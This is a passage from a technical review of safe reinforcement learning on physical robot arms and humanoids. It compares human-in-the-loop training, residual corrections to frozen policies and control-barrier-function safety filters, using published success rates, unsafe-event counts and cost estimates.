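Each scene's simulator took less than 20 minutes to build, because it did not have to reproduce the task. The simulated whiteboard, for example, had no marks to wipe off. Training the decoder took 10 million simulated steps, which would take about 278 hours on a physical robot.

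Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three alternatives. SERL trained on the physical robot from scratch. RLPD, a method that mixes earlier data with new experience, started with data from a simulated version of the task. The third was a policy trained entirely in simulation. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in ten tests after training, followed by the number of unsafe events during training on the robot.

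| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9, 1 | 0, 8 | 4, 34 | 2, – |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8, 4 | 0, 22 | 2, 37 | 2, – |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 26 | 4, – |
| Sweep rubbish into a hand-held bag | 7, 0 | 0, 9 | 0, 33 | 0, – |

The robot succeeded in 33 of 40 tests with SLAC and in none with SERL. It had 5 unsafe events in 200 minutes of training with SLAC, and 45 with SERL. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show how much the safety term contributed. SLAC also differs from SERL in its five-second movements, its codes and its learning algorithm, and Hu and colleagues did not train a decoder without the safety term. SERL was also at a disadvantage because it had no demonstrations, which it did have in the USB experiment.

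RLPD had the most unsafe events, almost three times as many as SERL, even though it started with simulated experience. The simulated data may have taught the robot to approach the board and table, where it could hit something, but not how to touch them gently. Similarly, Asayesh and colleagues say one of their comparison methods had few early violations partly because the robot was slow to engage with the task.

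Hu and colleagues leave automatic resets for SLAC to future work, so a person presumably still had to put the rubbish back on the table. The decoder is also specific to its scene. One decoder served both whiteboard tasks, even though the obstacle was missing from the simulator, but the table needed its own simulator and decoder. Because the decoder stays fixed, SLAC may be unable to learn a task that requires finer movements than the decoder can produce.

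### A person as the safety method

HIL-SERL relies on a human operator instead of a decoder like SLAC's. Before training, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the team trains a network to recognise success from camera images. During training, the operator watches the robot and, when it needs correcting, takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held controller for moving the arm. Each correction gives the robot an example to learn from and can prevent an accident.

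In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this work HIL-SERL required on five tasks with a different arm. The operator controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of its steps on average, ranging from 28.7 per cent for picking up an aubergine to 49.8 per cent for folding a towel. At the average rate, the operator would steer for about 51 minutes of a 2.5-hour training run but could not leave during the rest, so the run would take 2.5 hours of labour.

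Other teams need fewer corrections. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the operator stepped in only when failure was imminent but still avoidable. Corrections made up roughly 15 to 20 per cent of steps early in training and 0 to 3 per cent near the end. One trained operator still supervised every run, because nobody could predict when the robot would need help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* argues that constant supervision limits how long robots can train and on what scale, because people tire, react late and cost money.

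The operator also has to judge when not to intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* recommends completing the whole task for the robot in the first three to five trials. After that, if the robot strays far off course, the operator should let it explore until time runs out, and demonstrate the task again only after five failures in a row. Within fixed safety boundaries, this often worked better than frequent help. An overcautious operator can slow learning, just as an overcautious safety critic can. According to the paper, people cannot follow the procedure strictly, so results will vary with the operator.

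Deng and colleagues tried to automate the corrections. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task and takes over when that estimate stops rising for several steps. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards a promising position from earlier trials. With this system, the operator's share of steps fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, and fell on all five tasks. The success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with 20 tests per task, the rise could be due to chance.

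Deng and colleagues also added Failure-Aware RL, which predicts failures and recovers from them, to HIL-SERL. The operator's share fell only to 24.6 per cent. They argue that operators spend most of their effort on attempts that are safe but stuck. If so, a method that detects only danger cannot save most of the operator's time.

Automated correction also needs preparation, including recordings of earlier successes, failures and corrections, and an operator may still have to be present. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to intervene and what to do, but keeps a human ready to take over for safety.

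### When the preparation pays for itself

In a three-hour session of the USB experiment, the arm had 41 fewer unsafe events with SEVI, the recovery method that measures its own uncertainty, than with standard training. If each event takes two minutes to put right, SEVI would save about 82 minutes per session.

SEVI needed 200 recovery demonstrations, which would take 200 minutes at an assumed one minute each. It also needed 100 calibration trials of up to 12 seconds each, or 20 minutes in all. The preparation therefore takes 220 minutes and pays for itself in the third session:

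$$\frac{220}{41 \times 2} \approx 2.7$$

The calculation leaves out demonstrations of the full task, because both methods used them. It also leaves out the failed trials that Shithil and Liu recorded to train the safety critic. Recording those trials and marking by hand when each one first went wrong took extra work, so the true break-even point comes later.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed times. If one unsafe event in a hundred breaks a part that takes eight hours to replace, as in the last row of the table, avoiding 41 events saves another 197 minutes per session on average.

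| Assumption | Preparation | Average saving per session | Paid back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes per unsafe event | 220 min | 82 min | Session 3 |
| Half a minute per unsafe event | 220 min | 20.5 min | Session 11 |
| Two minutes per event, and for each of the 50 failed calibration trials | 320 min | 82 min | Session 4 |
| Two minutes per event, and one event in 100 breaks a part | 220 min | 279 min | Session 1 |

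So a single expensive breakage can matter more than all the minor accidents together. For one training session with a cheap circuit board, standard training probably takes less work. With a surgical arm, or any robot whose spare parts take weeks to arrive, the preparation can be worth the effort the first time it prevents a serious collision. The calculation also leaves out the higher success rate with SEVI.

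A larger saving may come from having one person supervise several robots at once. At two minutes per event, the 56 unsafe events in a standard session would occupy a supervisor for 112 of its 180 minutes, leaving too little time to look after a second arm. With SEVI, 15 events would take 30 minutes, so one person could in principle supervise several arms, but only if the arms could reset their own workspaces and wait safely when two needed help at once.

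### Fifty-four robot-hours for one comparison

Shithil and Liu's comparison of six methods took 54 robot-hours of training for a single task. Testing the 18 resulting policies took 900 more trials, or up to three hours. Training the six methods produced about 670 unsafe events in total. If each took two minutes to put right, that would add another 22 hours.

Even so, the experiment had only three sessions per method. Halving the statistical uncertainty would take four times as many sessions, or 216 robot-hours. Asayesh and colleagues ran six learners twice each on the rotating slot, which took roughly 36 robot-hours in total. Hu and colleagues covered more tasks, training three methods on four tasks in about ten robot-hours. But they apparently trained each method only once per task, so their results give little indication of how much a method varies from one run to the next.

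These costs help explain why so few teams compare safe and standard training on hardware. Standard training is more likely to break the robot, so a team has to risk its equipment to show how much its safety method helps.

### When a robot has to learn again

If a robot needs more training because its task has changed, HIL-SERL requires new demonstrations and a new network to recognise success. SLAC can reuse its decoder if the new task takes place in the same scene, but otherwise it needs another simulator and decoder. Changed surroundings can also make a safety method less reliable, as they did with SEVI's critic. If such a change comes before the third session, a team may have to repeat part of the preparation before the first round has saved as much work as it took.

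Worn actuators change how a robot moves in response to a command. In Asayesh and colleagues' simulation of a Franka arm, predictions that the arm would move exactly as commanded were wrong by 33 millimetres when contact, for instance with a table, held it back. A correction learned from recorded movements reduced the error to 2.4 millimetres and worked equally well on a second task with the same arm and controller. The correction therefore depends mainly on the machine, so it may remain valid for a new task but not after a gearbox wears. A policy trained before the wear may then need retraining even though its task and surroundings are the same.

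Retraining from scratch repeats the robot-hours and the accidents. For standard training on the USB task, that means about 56 more unsafe events per session. Continuing from the existing policy is usually quicker, but it can erase earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for old and new situations, so an update that improves its actions in one can make them worse in the other.

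Asayesh and colleagues first trained their arm to insert the object with the slot in one orientation, then turned the slot by 45 degrees after five successes. Even within this single task, they had to keep returning to earlier orientations so that the arm would not forget them, which used robot time on things it could already do. Success also dropped temporarily when a policy trained on recordings began to learn on the physical robot. A factory that retrains a working robot may therefore have to accept worse performance for a while.

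Every retrained policy needs new tests, including on tasks that nobody meant to change. Not counting resets, running fifty 12-second trials per task takes ten minutes for one task and more than three hours for twenty. If the team instead freezes the trained policy and adds a small correction for the new task, it can switch the correction off for the other nineteen.

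## Frozen robot policies corrected by a small learned policy

A frozen policy is one whose weights no longer change. Reinforcement learning can still train a second, much smaller policy to correct it. The robot starts with most of the task already learned, so it should need less practice, and switching off the correction restores the original policy exactly. The correction can change the finished action, the random noise from which some policies generate an action, or an internal code that the policy turns into movement.

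### Adding a correction to the action

Johannink and colleagues and Silver and colleagues introduced the first form in two papers of December 2018. As Gao, Hou and colleagues (2026) recount in *CANDO*, both groups added learned corrections to controllers that engineers had designed by hand or derived from a model, so the robot did not have to search for a complete policy from scratch. Today the frozen policy is more often a network that has learned from human demonstrations. The robot executes

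$$a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{res}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen policy, $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is the action it proposes, and $\pi_{\text{res}}$ is the residual policy. If each output of the residual policy lies between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is the largest possible correction. Suppose the frozen policy moves a gripper 20 mm to the right and $\lambda$ is 5 mm. The gripper then moves between 15 and 25 mm to the right, and up to 5 mm in the other directions.

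Training usually starts with corrections at or near zero, so the robot begins with the frozen policy's skill. The reward is the ordinary task reward, and any standard algorithm can train the residual policy, because the frozen policy can be treated as part of the environment.

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a UR5e industrial arm for three tasks with an aviation plug: placing it on a target, standing it upright and inserting it into a socket. The starting policies, trained on 50 to 80 demonstrations per task, succeeded 50 to 80 per cent of the time. After 40 to 90 minutes of training, during which an operator also corrected the robot, success rose above 90 per cent. With the same time limit, HIL-SERL, which trains a complete policy with an operator's help, did worse on the two tasks that required precise control of both position and angle.

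A residual policy can also use a sensor that the frozen policy lacks. In an insertion task tested by Liu and colleagues, the gripper hid the socket from the cameras, and the corrected policy succeeded half the time with vision and joint readings alone. When they gave the residual policy force readings from the wrist, success rose to 93 per cent.

### Steering the policy from inside

A diffusion policy generates an action by starting with random numbers, called noise, and refining them over several steps. Policies based on flow matching, a related technique, work in much the same way. In the same scene, different starting noise can lead to different actions. For example, if the arm can pass a cup on either side, some starting noise makes it go left and some makes it go right.

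Diffusion steering with reinforcement learning (DSRL), which Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a small policy to choose the noise:

$$w_t = \pi_{\text{noise}}(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the noise. If the robot succeeds more often when it passes on the left, the small policy learns to choose noise that leads to the left. The frozen policy still generates every action, so the robot's movements tend to resemble those in its demonstrations. DSRL also keeps each noise value within a fixed range, which makes training more stable. However, the robot can't learn a movement that the frozen policy would never generate from any noise.

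In the third form, the frozen policy computes an internal code $z_t$, a short list of numbers, and a frozen decoder $D$ turns it into movement. The small policy shifts the code before decoding:

$$a_t = D(z_t + \Delta z_t)$$

When the shift $\Delta z_t$ is zero, the robot does exactly what it did before. A small shift can change many joints at once, because the decoder has learned which joints usually move together.

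### A marker in a robot hand

*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares shifting an internal code with correcting the joints directly. The robot has 54 joints, seven in each of its two arms and 20 in each of its two hands. It learned five tasks with a marker pen, from picking up the pen to writing a word. The frozen policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA with 3.35 billion weights.

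The team first trained an encoder and a decoder that compress the 20 joint commands of each hand into nine numbers. This works because fingers rarely move independently. The training data included human hand movements reconstructed from video and recordings of people operating similar robots. The VLA then learned to output the nine numbers for each hand instead of the joint commands.

For three of the tasks, demonstrations and human corrections were enough to reach 100 per cent success. The other two were harder:

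- Passing the marker from the right hand to the left succeeded 10 per cent of the time after 200 demonstrations, and 70 per cent after another 100 attempts that an operator corrected.
- Rotating the marker within one hand succeeded 50 per cent of the time after 200 demonstrations. Operators could not correct this task, because their method returned the robot to its position a few seconds before the mistake, and it had no way to put the marker back between the fingers.

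Zhu and colleagues then froze the VLA and trained a small policy and its critics, with 3.2 million weights in total. The only reward was −1 at the end of a failed attempt. For comparison, they trained another residual policy that corrected the joints directly, using the same algorithm, robot time and safety limits. They set the random noise to move the joints by similar amounts in both cases. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

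| Task | Frozen policy | With joint corrections | With code corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the marker to the other hand | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Rotate the marker in one hand | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On the rotation task, the difference between the two kinds of correction is far too large to be due to chance in the 20 trials. On the passing task, the difference between 16 and 20 successes could be due to chance, but the improvement from the frozen policy's 14 successes to 20 probably is not. Even with 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

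Code corrections probably worked better because they made exploration more useful. If each of 20 joints can move slightly up or down, there are about a million combinations, and most of them loosen the grip on the marker. Nine code values have only 512 such combinations, and each decodes into a coordinated hand movement. Zhu and colleagues saw that random joint corrections often produced uncoordinated movements. The gap between the two methods may have been smaller on the passing task because it also needed corrections to the arms, which the code does not compress.

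Each method trained on each task for 3,000 steps of 0.83 seconds, or about 42 minutes of movement over 150 attempts. With code corrections, the rotation task reached 100 per cent success after 100 attempts and the passing task after 150. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts took 1.2 hours of an operator's time, including resets, so the residual training took 1.2 hours for rotation and 1.8 for passing. The whole procedure took 5.2 hours for rotation and 9.7 for passing, most of it spent on demonstrations and corrections. When the team spent the same total hours on demonstrations and corrections alone, success reached roughly 55 per cent for rotation and 75 per cent for passing.

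These totals leave out the recordings used to train the encoder and decoder. The team had about 38 million frames per hand, which would be around 350 hours at 30 frames per second. A laboratory with a new hand would have to find comparable data, although it could then reuse the code for every task with that hand. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the hand, so a test by another laboratory would be valuable.

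Zhu and colleagues found that residual training helped little when the frozen policy succeeded in fewer than about 20 per cent of trials, and helped consistently when it succeeded in more than about 50 per cent. They did not systematically test policies between those rates. They did not report how often the robot dropped the marker or strained a joint during training, so the experiment shows that the corrections are efficient but not that they are safer.

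### Shifting the code for the scene

In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) shift a code that describes what the robot observes, rather than a movement as in the hand experiment. Their frozen policy summarises camera images and joint readings, compresses the summary into a code of usually 8 to 32 numbers, and generates an action from it. Shifting the code might, for example, make the robot reach as if an orange lay slightly further to the left.

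They tested this on four physical tasks: putting half an orange on a juicer, flipping a model egg, opening a latched box with two arms, and inserting banknotes into a wallet. Success rose by an average of 33.7 percentage points over the frozen policies. The improvement took between 3.5 and 12.5 hours per task, much longer than in the hand experiment. The banknote task was the slowest, with 949 attempts, but its success rate rose from 20 to 77.5 per cent. A frozen policy with a low success rate can therefore improve if it already makes the right movements but at the wrong time. If a movement is missing, such as flattening a bent banknote, Yu and colleagues recommend new demonstrations.

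They also trained an ordinary action residual on the first three tasks. The code method's success rate was about 12.5 percentage points higher on the egg task and 7.5 points higher on the box task. These gaps are about five and three attempts out of 40, from one training run per method, so they are weak evidence that the code method succeeds more often.

The two methods differed more clearly in how smoothly the robot moved. On the orange task, Yu and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as 88.0 metres per second cubed with the action residual and 46.3 with the code method, at the same average speed. The action residual also needed a smoothing filter for the egg task, where oscillations often caused it to fail.

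A simulated task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, included the frozen policy in the same comparison:

| Policy | Success | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| With action residual | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| With action residual, strongly smoothed in training | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| With shifted code | 98.7% | 19.7 |

The gentler method still doubled the frozen policy's jerk. Freezing the weights does not guarantee that the robot will move as smoothly as before, even if the corrections are small enough to keep most of its behaviour.

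In simulations of the same task, final success depended on the size of the shifts. It was 86 per cent with a scale of 0.1, 98 per cent at 0.2 and 74 per cent at 0.5, where the shifted codes probably lay too far from those the decoder had learned to handle. Limiting the corrections can therefore improve learning as well as restrain the robot, but someone has to find the right limit.

### Correcting the noise and the action together

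Gao and colleagues combined noise steering with an action residual. They argue that the fixed limits of earlier noise methods are a poor guide to behaviour, because a large change in the noise may produce a useful action and a small change may not. Their method lets the noise change freely but adds two checks. Its critic gives lower scores to actions that differ from both the recorded data and the frozen policy's own proposals. A gate then decides whether to use the changed noise:

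$$a = a_{\text{base}} + b\,(a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{base}}) + a_{\text{res}}$$

Here $a_{\text{base}}$ is the original action, $a_{\text{noise}}$ is the action generated from the changed noise, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the residual. The gate $b$ is 1 if the critic's estimated gain in reward is large enough, and 0 otherwise.

Across five simulated tasks, the robot reached a final success rate of 91.4 per cent, 4.1 percentage points higher than the best method that corrected only the noise or only the action. Simply adding DSRL to an existing action residual did not improve performance. Gao and colleagues found that the combination helps only when both parts are about equally good on their own.

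The gate compares expected reward, not risk, so it does not protect the robot from harm. If a forceful insertion succeeds more often, the gate will tend to open for it. The action residual also stays active when the gate is closed.

### Adapting to motors that respond differently

A frozen policy can fail because the machine has changed, even when its plan is right. Hirschowitz and Ramos (2026), in *Warp*, compare three ways to transform the action $z$ that a frozen policy proposes:

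$$a = z + \delta, \qquad a = \alpha z + \delta, \qquad a = S(z)$$

The first shifts the action, the second also rescales it, and the third passes it through a smooth curve $S$ that always rises. A small network sets the shift, scale or curve from the robot's current state. Friction can make a motor ignore small commands but respond normally to large ones. A shift changes both by the same amount, while a curve can enlarge small commands and leave large ones almost unchanged. Because the curve always rises, a larger command stays larger than a smaller one.

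Hirschowitz and Ramos tested these transformations on four simulated tasks after making objects heavier or a hole tighter. The curve recovered 88 per cent of the lost reward, compared with 21 per cent for a shift, when trained with an algorithm that tries random changes to the network's weights and follows those that raise the reward. With PPO, no transformation was best on every task. On one task, retraining the whole policy gave the highest success rate.

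They also trained a small physical arm, the SO101, to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. The frozen policy from simulation succeeded in 45 per cent of 20 tests. After 50 training attempts per method, the ordinary residual succeeded in 65 per cent and the curve in 70 per cent, a difference of one test. With so few tests, even the gain from 45 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. The improvement in speed was more convincing. The median successful insertion took 3.25 seconds with the curve and 4.65 seconds with the ordinary residual.

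Motors can also change during a single day's work, as they heat up or the supply voltage drops. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use the temperature, current and voltage that most servo motors already report to adjust each command:

$$a' = \text{clip}(\gamma a + \delta,\; -1,\; 1)$$

A small network chooses the gain $\gamma$ and offset $\delta$, and "clip" keeps the result within the permitted range. The network learns from demonstrations and an assumed model of how heat and voltage weaken the motors, without reinforcement learning or practice on the robot. If a hot motor delivers half the usual movement, the ideal correction doubles a command of 0.3 to 0.6. A command of 0.8 would need to become 1.6, but the limit is 1, so the robot still moves too little.

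Sagar and Senanayake report a 10 to 15 per cent improvement in success on a heated physical arm. In a simulated test where the motors weakened differently from the assumed model, the learned network raised success from 25.6 to 31.8 per cent. Dividing each command by the motor's assumed remaining strength gave 30.6 per cent, so the network was only slightly better than a simple formula. On a simulated stacking task with low voltage, the network reduced one policy's success from 11 to 1 per cent.

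The network leaves every command unchanged when all readings are normal, but Sagar and Senanayake warn that this does not show the robot is safe when its motors are under stress. Driving a hot motor harder may heat it further, so the robot still needs an independent temperature limit.

### One correction for several tasks

A robot that learns many tasks could store a separate correction for each, but the number of corrections would keep growing. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, combine those that change the frozen policy in similar ways. Their method feeds the same observations to two residual policies and multiplies two measures of agreement:

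$$\text{consistency} = \text{agreement in direction} \times \text{agreement in size}$$

Suppose one policy moves the gripper 2 mm to the right and a second moves it 1 mm to the right. The directions match, so the score for direction is 1. The score for size is twice the smaller correction divided by the sum of both, or 2/3. The combined score, 0.67, is above the threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm merges the policies. If the second policy moved the gripper 2 mm to the left, the combined score would be −1 and the policies would stay separate. The method uses averages over many observations.

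In the physical experiment, a Franka arm with a 16-joint hand learned to place a cube and an apple in a box, then a steel and a plastic cup on a plate. The frozen policy had already seen demonstrations of all four tasks. The algorithm merged the first two corrections into one and the last two into another. Across the four stages of training, average success on the tasks learned so far was 75 per cent. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 7 percentage points as the robot learned later ones.

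In simulation, a VLA that the team fine-tuned on one task after another lost 98 points on earlier tasks in one set of five and 70 in another. With ResMerge, the losses were 2 and 1. This supports the idea that freezing the main policy prevents catastrophic forgetting, but the comparison isn't even, because the fine-tuned VLA learned from demonstrations and camera images, while the residual policies learned by reinforcement learning and received exact object positions from the simulator.

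Merging also loses part of the benefit of keeping corrections separate. The merged policy needs more practice on every task it handles, so the robot explores again on tasks it had already learned, and the team has to retest them.

The table lists the hardware results for methods that correct a frozen policy. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but the table does show how long each correction took to train.

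| Study | What it corrects | Change in success | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Action, with an operator's help | From 50–80% to over 90% | 40 to 90 minutes per task |
| Zhu and colleagues, marker tasks | Code for hand movement | From 70% and 50% to 100% | 42 minutes of movement per task |
| Yu and colleagues | Code for the scene | 33.7 points higher on average | 3.5 to 12.5 hours per task |
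| Hirschowitz and Ramos | Action, through a curve | From 45% to 70% | 50 attempts |
| Sagar and Senanayake | Action, from motor readings | 10 to 15% higher under heating | None on the robot |

### Small corrections can add up

A bounded correction keeps each step close to what the frozen policy would have done, but it does not bound the whole path. If a residual policy can add up to 5 mm per step and the robot takes ten steps per second, the gripper can end up 50 mm off course after one second. In general, after $T$ steps,

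$$\Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Bigr\| \le T\,\delta_{\max}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the correction at step $t$ and $\delta_{\max}$ is its limit. Purely random corrections would partly cancel out. Ten independent moves of 5 mm to the left or right typically add up to about 16 mm. But a trained policy repeats corrections that led to reward, so they are more likely to point the same way.

The calculation assumes that each command is a movement from the current position and that the frozen policy does not react to the drift. If the frozen policy instead removes a fraction $k$ of the deviation at every step while the residual policy adds 5 mm, the deviation settles where the two balance, at $5/k$ mm. That is 10 mm when $k$ is 0.5 and 50 mm when $k$ is 0.1. But nobody knows $k$ for a neural network in places its demonstrations never covered, and a large deviation takes the robot to such places.

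The hand experiment shows the same accumulation on a real robot. Zhu and colleagues limited each arm correction to 0.002 per command, in the units of the arm's commands, but the corrections can add up to 0.05 over the 25 commands of a step. During training, the algorithm also added random noise after applying this limit. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per command, five times the limit, which grew to 0.05 by the end of a step. A final check prevented any joint command from changing by more than 10 degrees at a time. At 30 commands per second, this allows up to 300 degrees per second, so the check can stop a sudden jump but not a steady drift.

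Limits on noise or on an internal code are even harder to convert into distances. Zhu and colleagues also limited the hand codes to the range that covered almost all of the decoder's training data. This makes unusual hand shapes less likely, but an ordinary grip can still crush a fragile object or close at the wrong moment.

The frozen policy may also be unsafe. In Peng and colleagues' changed scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ often dropped or knocked over tableware on the physical arm even when it completed the task. Small corrections to such a policy leave much of this behavior in place. The rewards in the marker experiment and in Yu and colleagues' tasks depended only on success or failure, so they did not penalize the robot for knocking over a cup if the task still succeeded.

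Switching off the correction immediately restores the old policy. Loading a saved copy of the weights does the same after ordinary retraining, but a robot can also switch off a residual correction in the middle of a movement, or use it for one task and not another. Switching it off does not reverse what the robot has already done. If the correction has pushed a plug into a socket at an angle, the frozen policy takes over with the plug already jammed, and it may not have been trained on any demonstrations of how to pull it out.

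### An operator who can step in

Liu and colleagues had an operator watch the training because random exploration can be dangerous even around a frozen policy. When the operator moves a hand-held controller, that input replaces the learned correction:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \lambda\,a_t^{\text{human}} & \text{if the operator intervenes} \\ \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \lambda\,a_t^{\text{res}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

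The robot stores the operator's corrections in both its own experience and the demonstrations, and draws half of each training batch from each set. The residual policy therefore trains on good corrections more often than it would by chance.

In one hour of training on the plug insertion task, excessive force or a joint limit triggered 15 emergency stops without the operator's help and 2 with it. The difference is probably not due to chance, although it comes from one hour per method on a single task. The 15 stops are direct evidence that freezing a policy and scaling down its corrections does not make exploration safe. They happened every four minutes on average, nearly as often as the unsafe events with standard SERL on the USB task, which happened about every three minutes. The tasks and the definitions of a violation differ, so this comparison does not show which method is safer.

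The operator's corrections are also limited, because the formula scales them by $\lambda$. If the frozen policy pushes forward by 20 mm and the largest correction is 5 mm, the operator can reduce the movement to 15 mm but not reverse it. In a dangerous situation, the operator has to end the attempt and trigger a reset.

Liu and colleagues did not report emergency stops for HIL-SERL. Their experiment therefore measures how much the operator improved safety, but not whether correcting a frozen policy causes fewer accidents than retraining it. To find out, a team would have to test both methods with the same initial policy, arm and operator, and count the emergency stops.

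## Frozen robot policies checked by a safety filter

The small corrections that Liu and colleagues trained for their plug-inserting arm improved its skill but did not prevent emergency stops. A safety filter instead keeps the policy frozen and changes only actions that would break a limit. If the filter is enough to keep the robot safe, training does not have to address safety, and engineers can change the limits later, such as when they move an arm to a bench beside a wall.

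A policy that never trained with its filter may lose some performance when the filter is added, as the drone experiments showed. The filter's protection also depends on how well engineers can predict the robot's movements. They can usually write down a good model for an arm or a humanoid, but usually not for a hand that turns a wineglass between its fingertips.

### Slowing down before a wall

A control barrier function, $h$, is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

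$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a rate constant that engineers choose. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a robot is 0.10 m from a wall and $h$ is that distance. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at the same rate, so the inequality becomes $v \le \alpha h$. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the robot can approach at up to $2 \times 0.10 = 0.2$ m/s. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.2 m/s. It doesn't change a command of 0.15 m/s or any command that moves the robot away from the wall. At 0.05 m, the limit drops to 0.1 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit halves its distance every 0.35 seconds and in theory never touches the wall.

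The rate constant determines how early the filter intervenes. With a value of 2, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s has to start slowing down 0.25 m from the wall, at 1 m/s². With a value of 5, it can keep its speed until it is 0.10 m away, but then it has to brake at 2.5 m/s², which may be more than its motors can deliver.

### When the robot cannot change speed at once

The example assumes that the filter can set the robot's speed directly. Many arms and legged robots are instead controlled through torque, which determines acceleration. Their current speed results from earlier commands, so the filter needs a condition on acceleration.

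Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use such a second-order condition. At their lowest damping setting, it amounts to

$$a \le \alpha^2 h - 2\alpha v$$

where $a$ is the acceleration towards the wall. With a rate constant of 2 and a distance of 0.10 m, the limit is $0.4 - 4v$. An arm approaching at 0.05 m/s may still speed up, by up to 0.2 m/s². At 0.2 m/s it has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more, and at 0.5 m/s it has to brake at 1.6 m/s² or more.

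At 0.5 m/s, however, the filter may act too late. If the arm brakes only as hard as the inequality requires, it hits the wall after a third of a second, still moving at about 0.15 m/s. The condition guarantees safety only if the approach speed is at most $\alpha h$, here 0.2 m/s, when the filter takes over. A filter that has been running since the arm was far away keeps its speed within this limit, provided the motors can brake hard enough.

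Some of a robot arm's limits involve more than one joint. For example, a policy might output accelerations of 3 and 1 rad/s² for two joints when the forearm would hit the robot's body unless the two add up to at most 2. Each acceleration is within its joint's own limit, so capping the joints separately at those limits would not prevent the collision. The nearest permitted pair is 2 and 0 rad/s², which reduces each by 1.

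For a whole robot, a small optimisation called a quadratic programme finds the nearest permitted command:

$$\min_{\ddot q}\; \|\tau(\ddot q) - \tau_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\ddot q \le b, \qquad \tau(\ddot q) = M\ddot q + c - \hat\tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\ddot q$ is the list of joint accelerations, $\tau_{\text{policy}}$ is the torque the policy outputs, and $A$ and $b$ contain all the limits. The equation on the right converts accelerations into torques using the robot's inertia $M$, the effects of gravity and current motion $c$, and an estimate of outside forces $\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}$. Muraccioli and colleagues also tried a version that finds the nearest acceleration instead of the nearest torque. On their humanoid, the torque version changed the policy's torques by 79 per cent less on average and was less sensitive to errors in the model.

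### A filter added to constrained training

The first test used the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, with a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. When the arm moved back and forth between two familiar targets, the filter did not measurably change its path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

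The second robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained with Constraints as Terminations, Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, which removes part of the future reward after each violation. The training limits covered joint angles, torque and collisions between the ankles. The filter added limits on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts. The team ran the policy for about a minute with each version of the filter and a minute without it. The table shows violations per second on the physical robot, counted over all joints.

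| Limit | Policy alone | With filter, nearest torque | With filter, nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version of the filter reduced violations by 92 per cent, almost entirely by keeping torque within its limits. Capping each motor's torque would probably have done the same. Speed violations hardly changed. The rates correspond to roughly 63 speed violations over one minute without the filter and 48 or 79 with it, depending on the version, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

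Even in simulation, the policy trained with constraints exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times per second without the filter, so the sim-to-real gap explains only part of the problem on the physical robot. Both versions of the filter removed every violation in simulation.

Muraccioli and colleagues measured the filter's effect on walking only in simulation, because of the risk to the hardware. They commanded the robot to walk fast on flat ground and ended each trial when it fell, violated a constraint or reached 60 seconds. With the policy alone, every trial ended in a violation, after a median of 2.59 seconds. Capping the torque did not change this, because the violations involved joint limits and collisions. With the filter, the robot violated no constraints but fell after 2.96 or 3.10 seconds, depending on the version.

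The filter did not improve the robot's balance. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, the robot stayed up for about as long as it did with the filter. The filter's limits did not include falling, which may damage a humanoid more than bending a joint one degree past its limit. On uneven ground, the robot lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter. Falls ended 42 to 53 per cent of the filtered trials there, and many of the others still ended in a violation.

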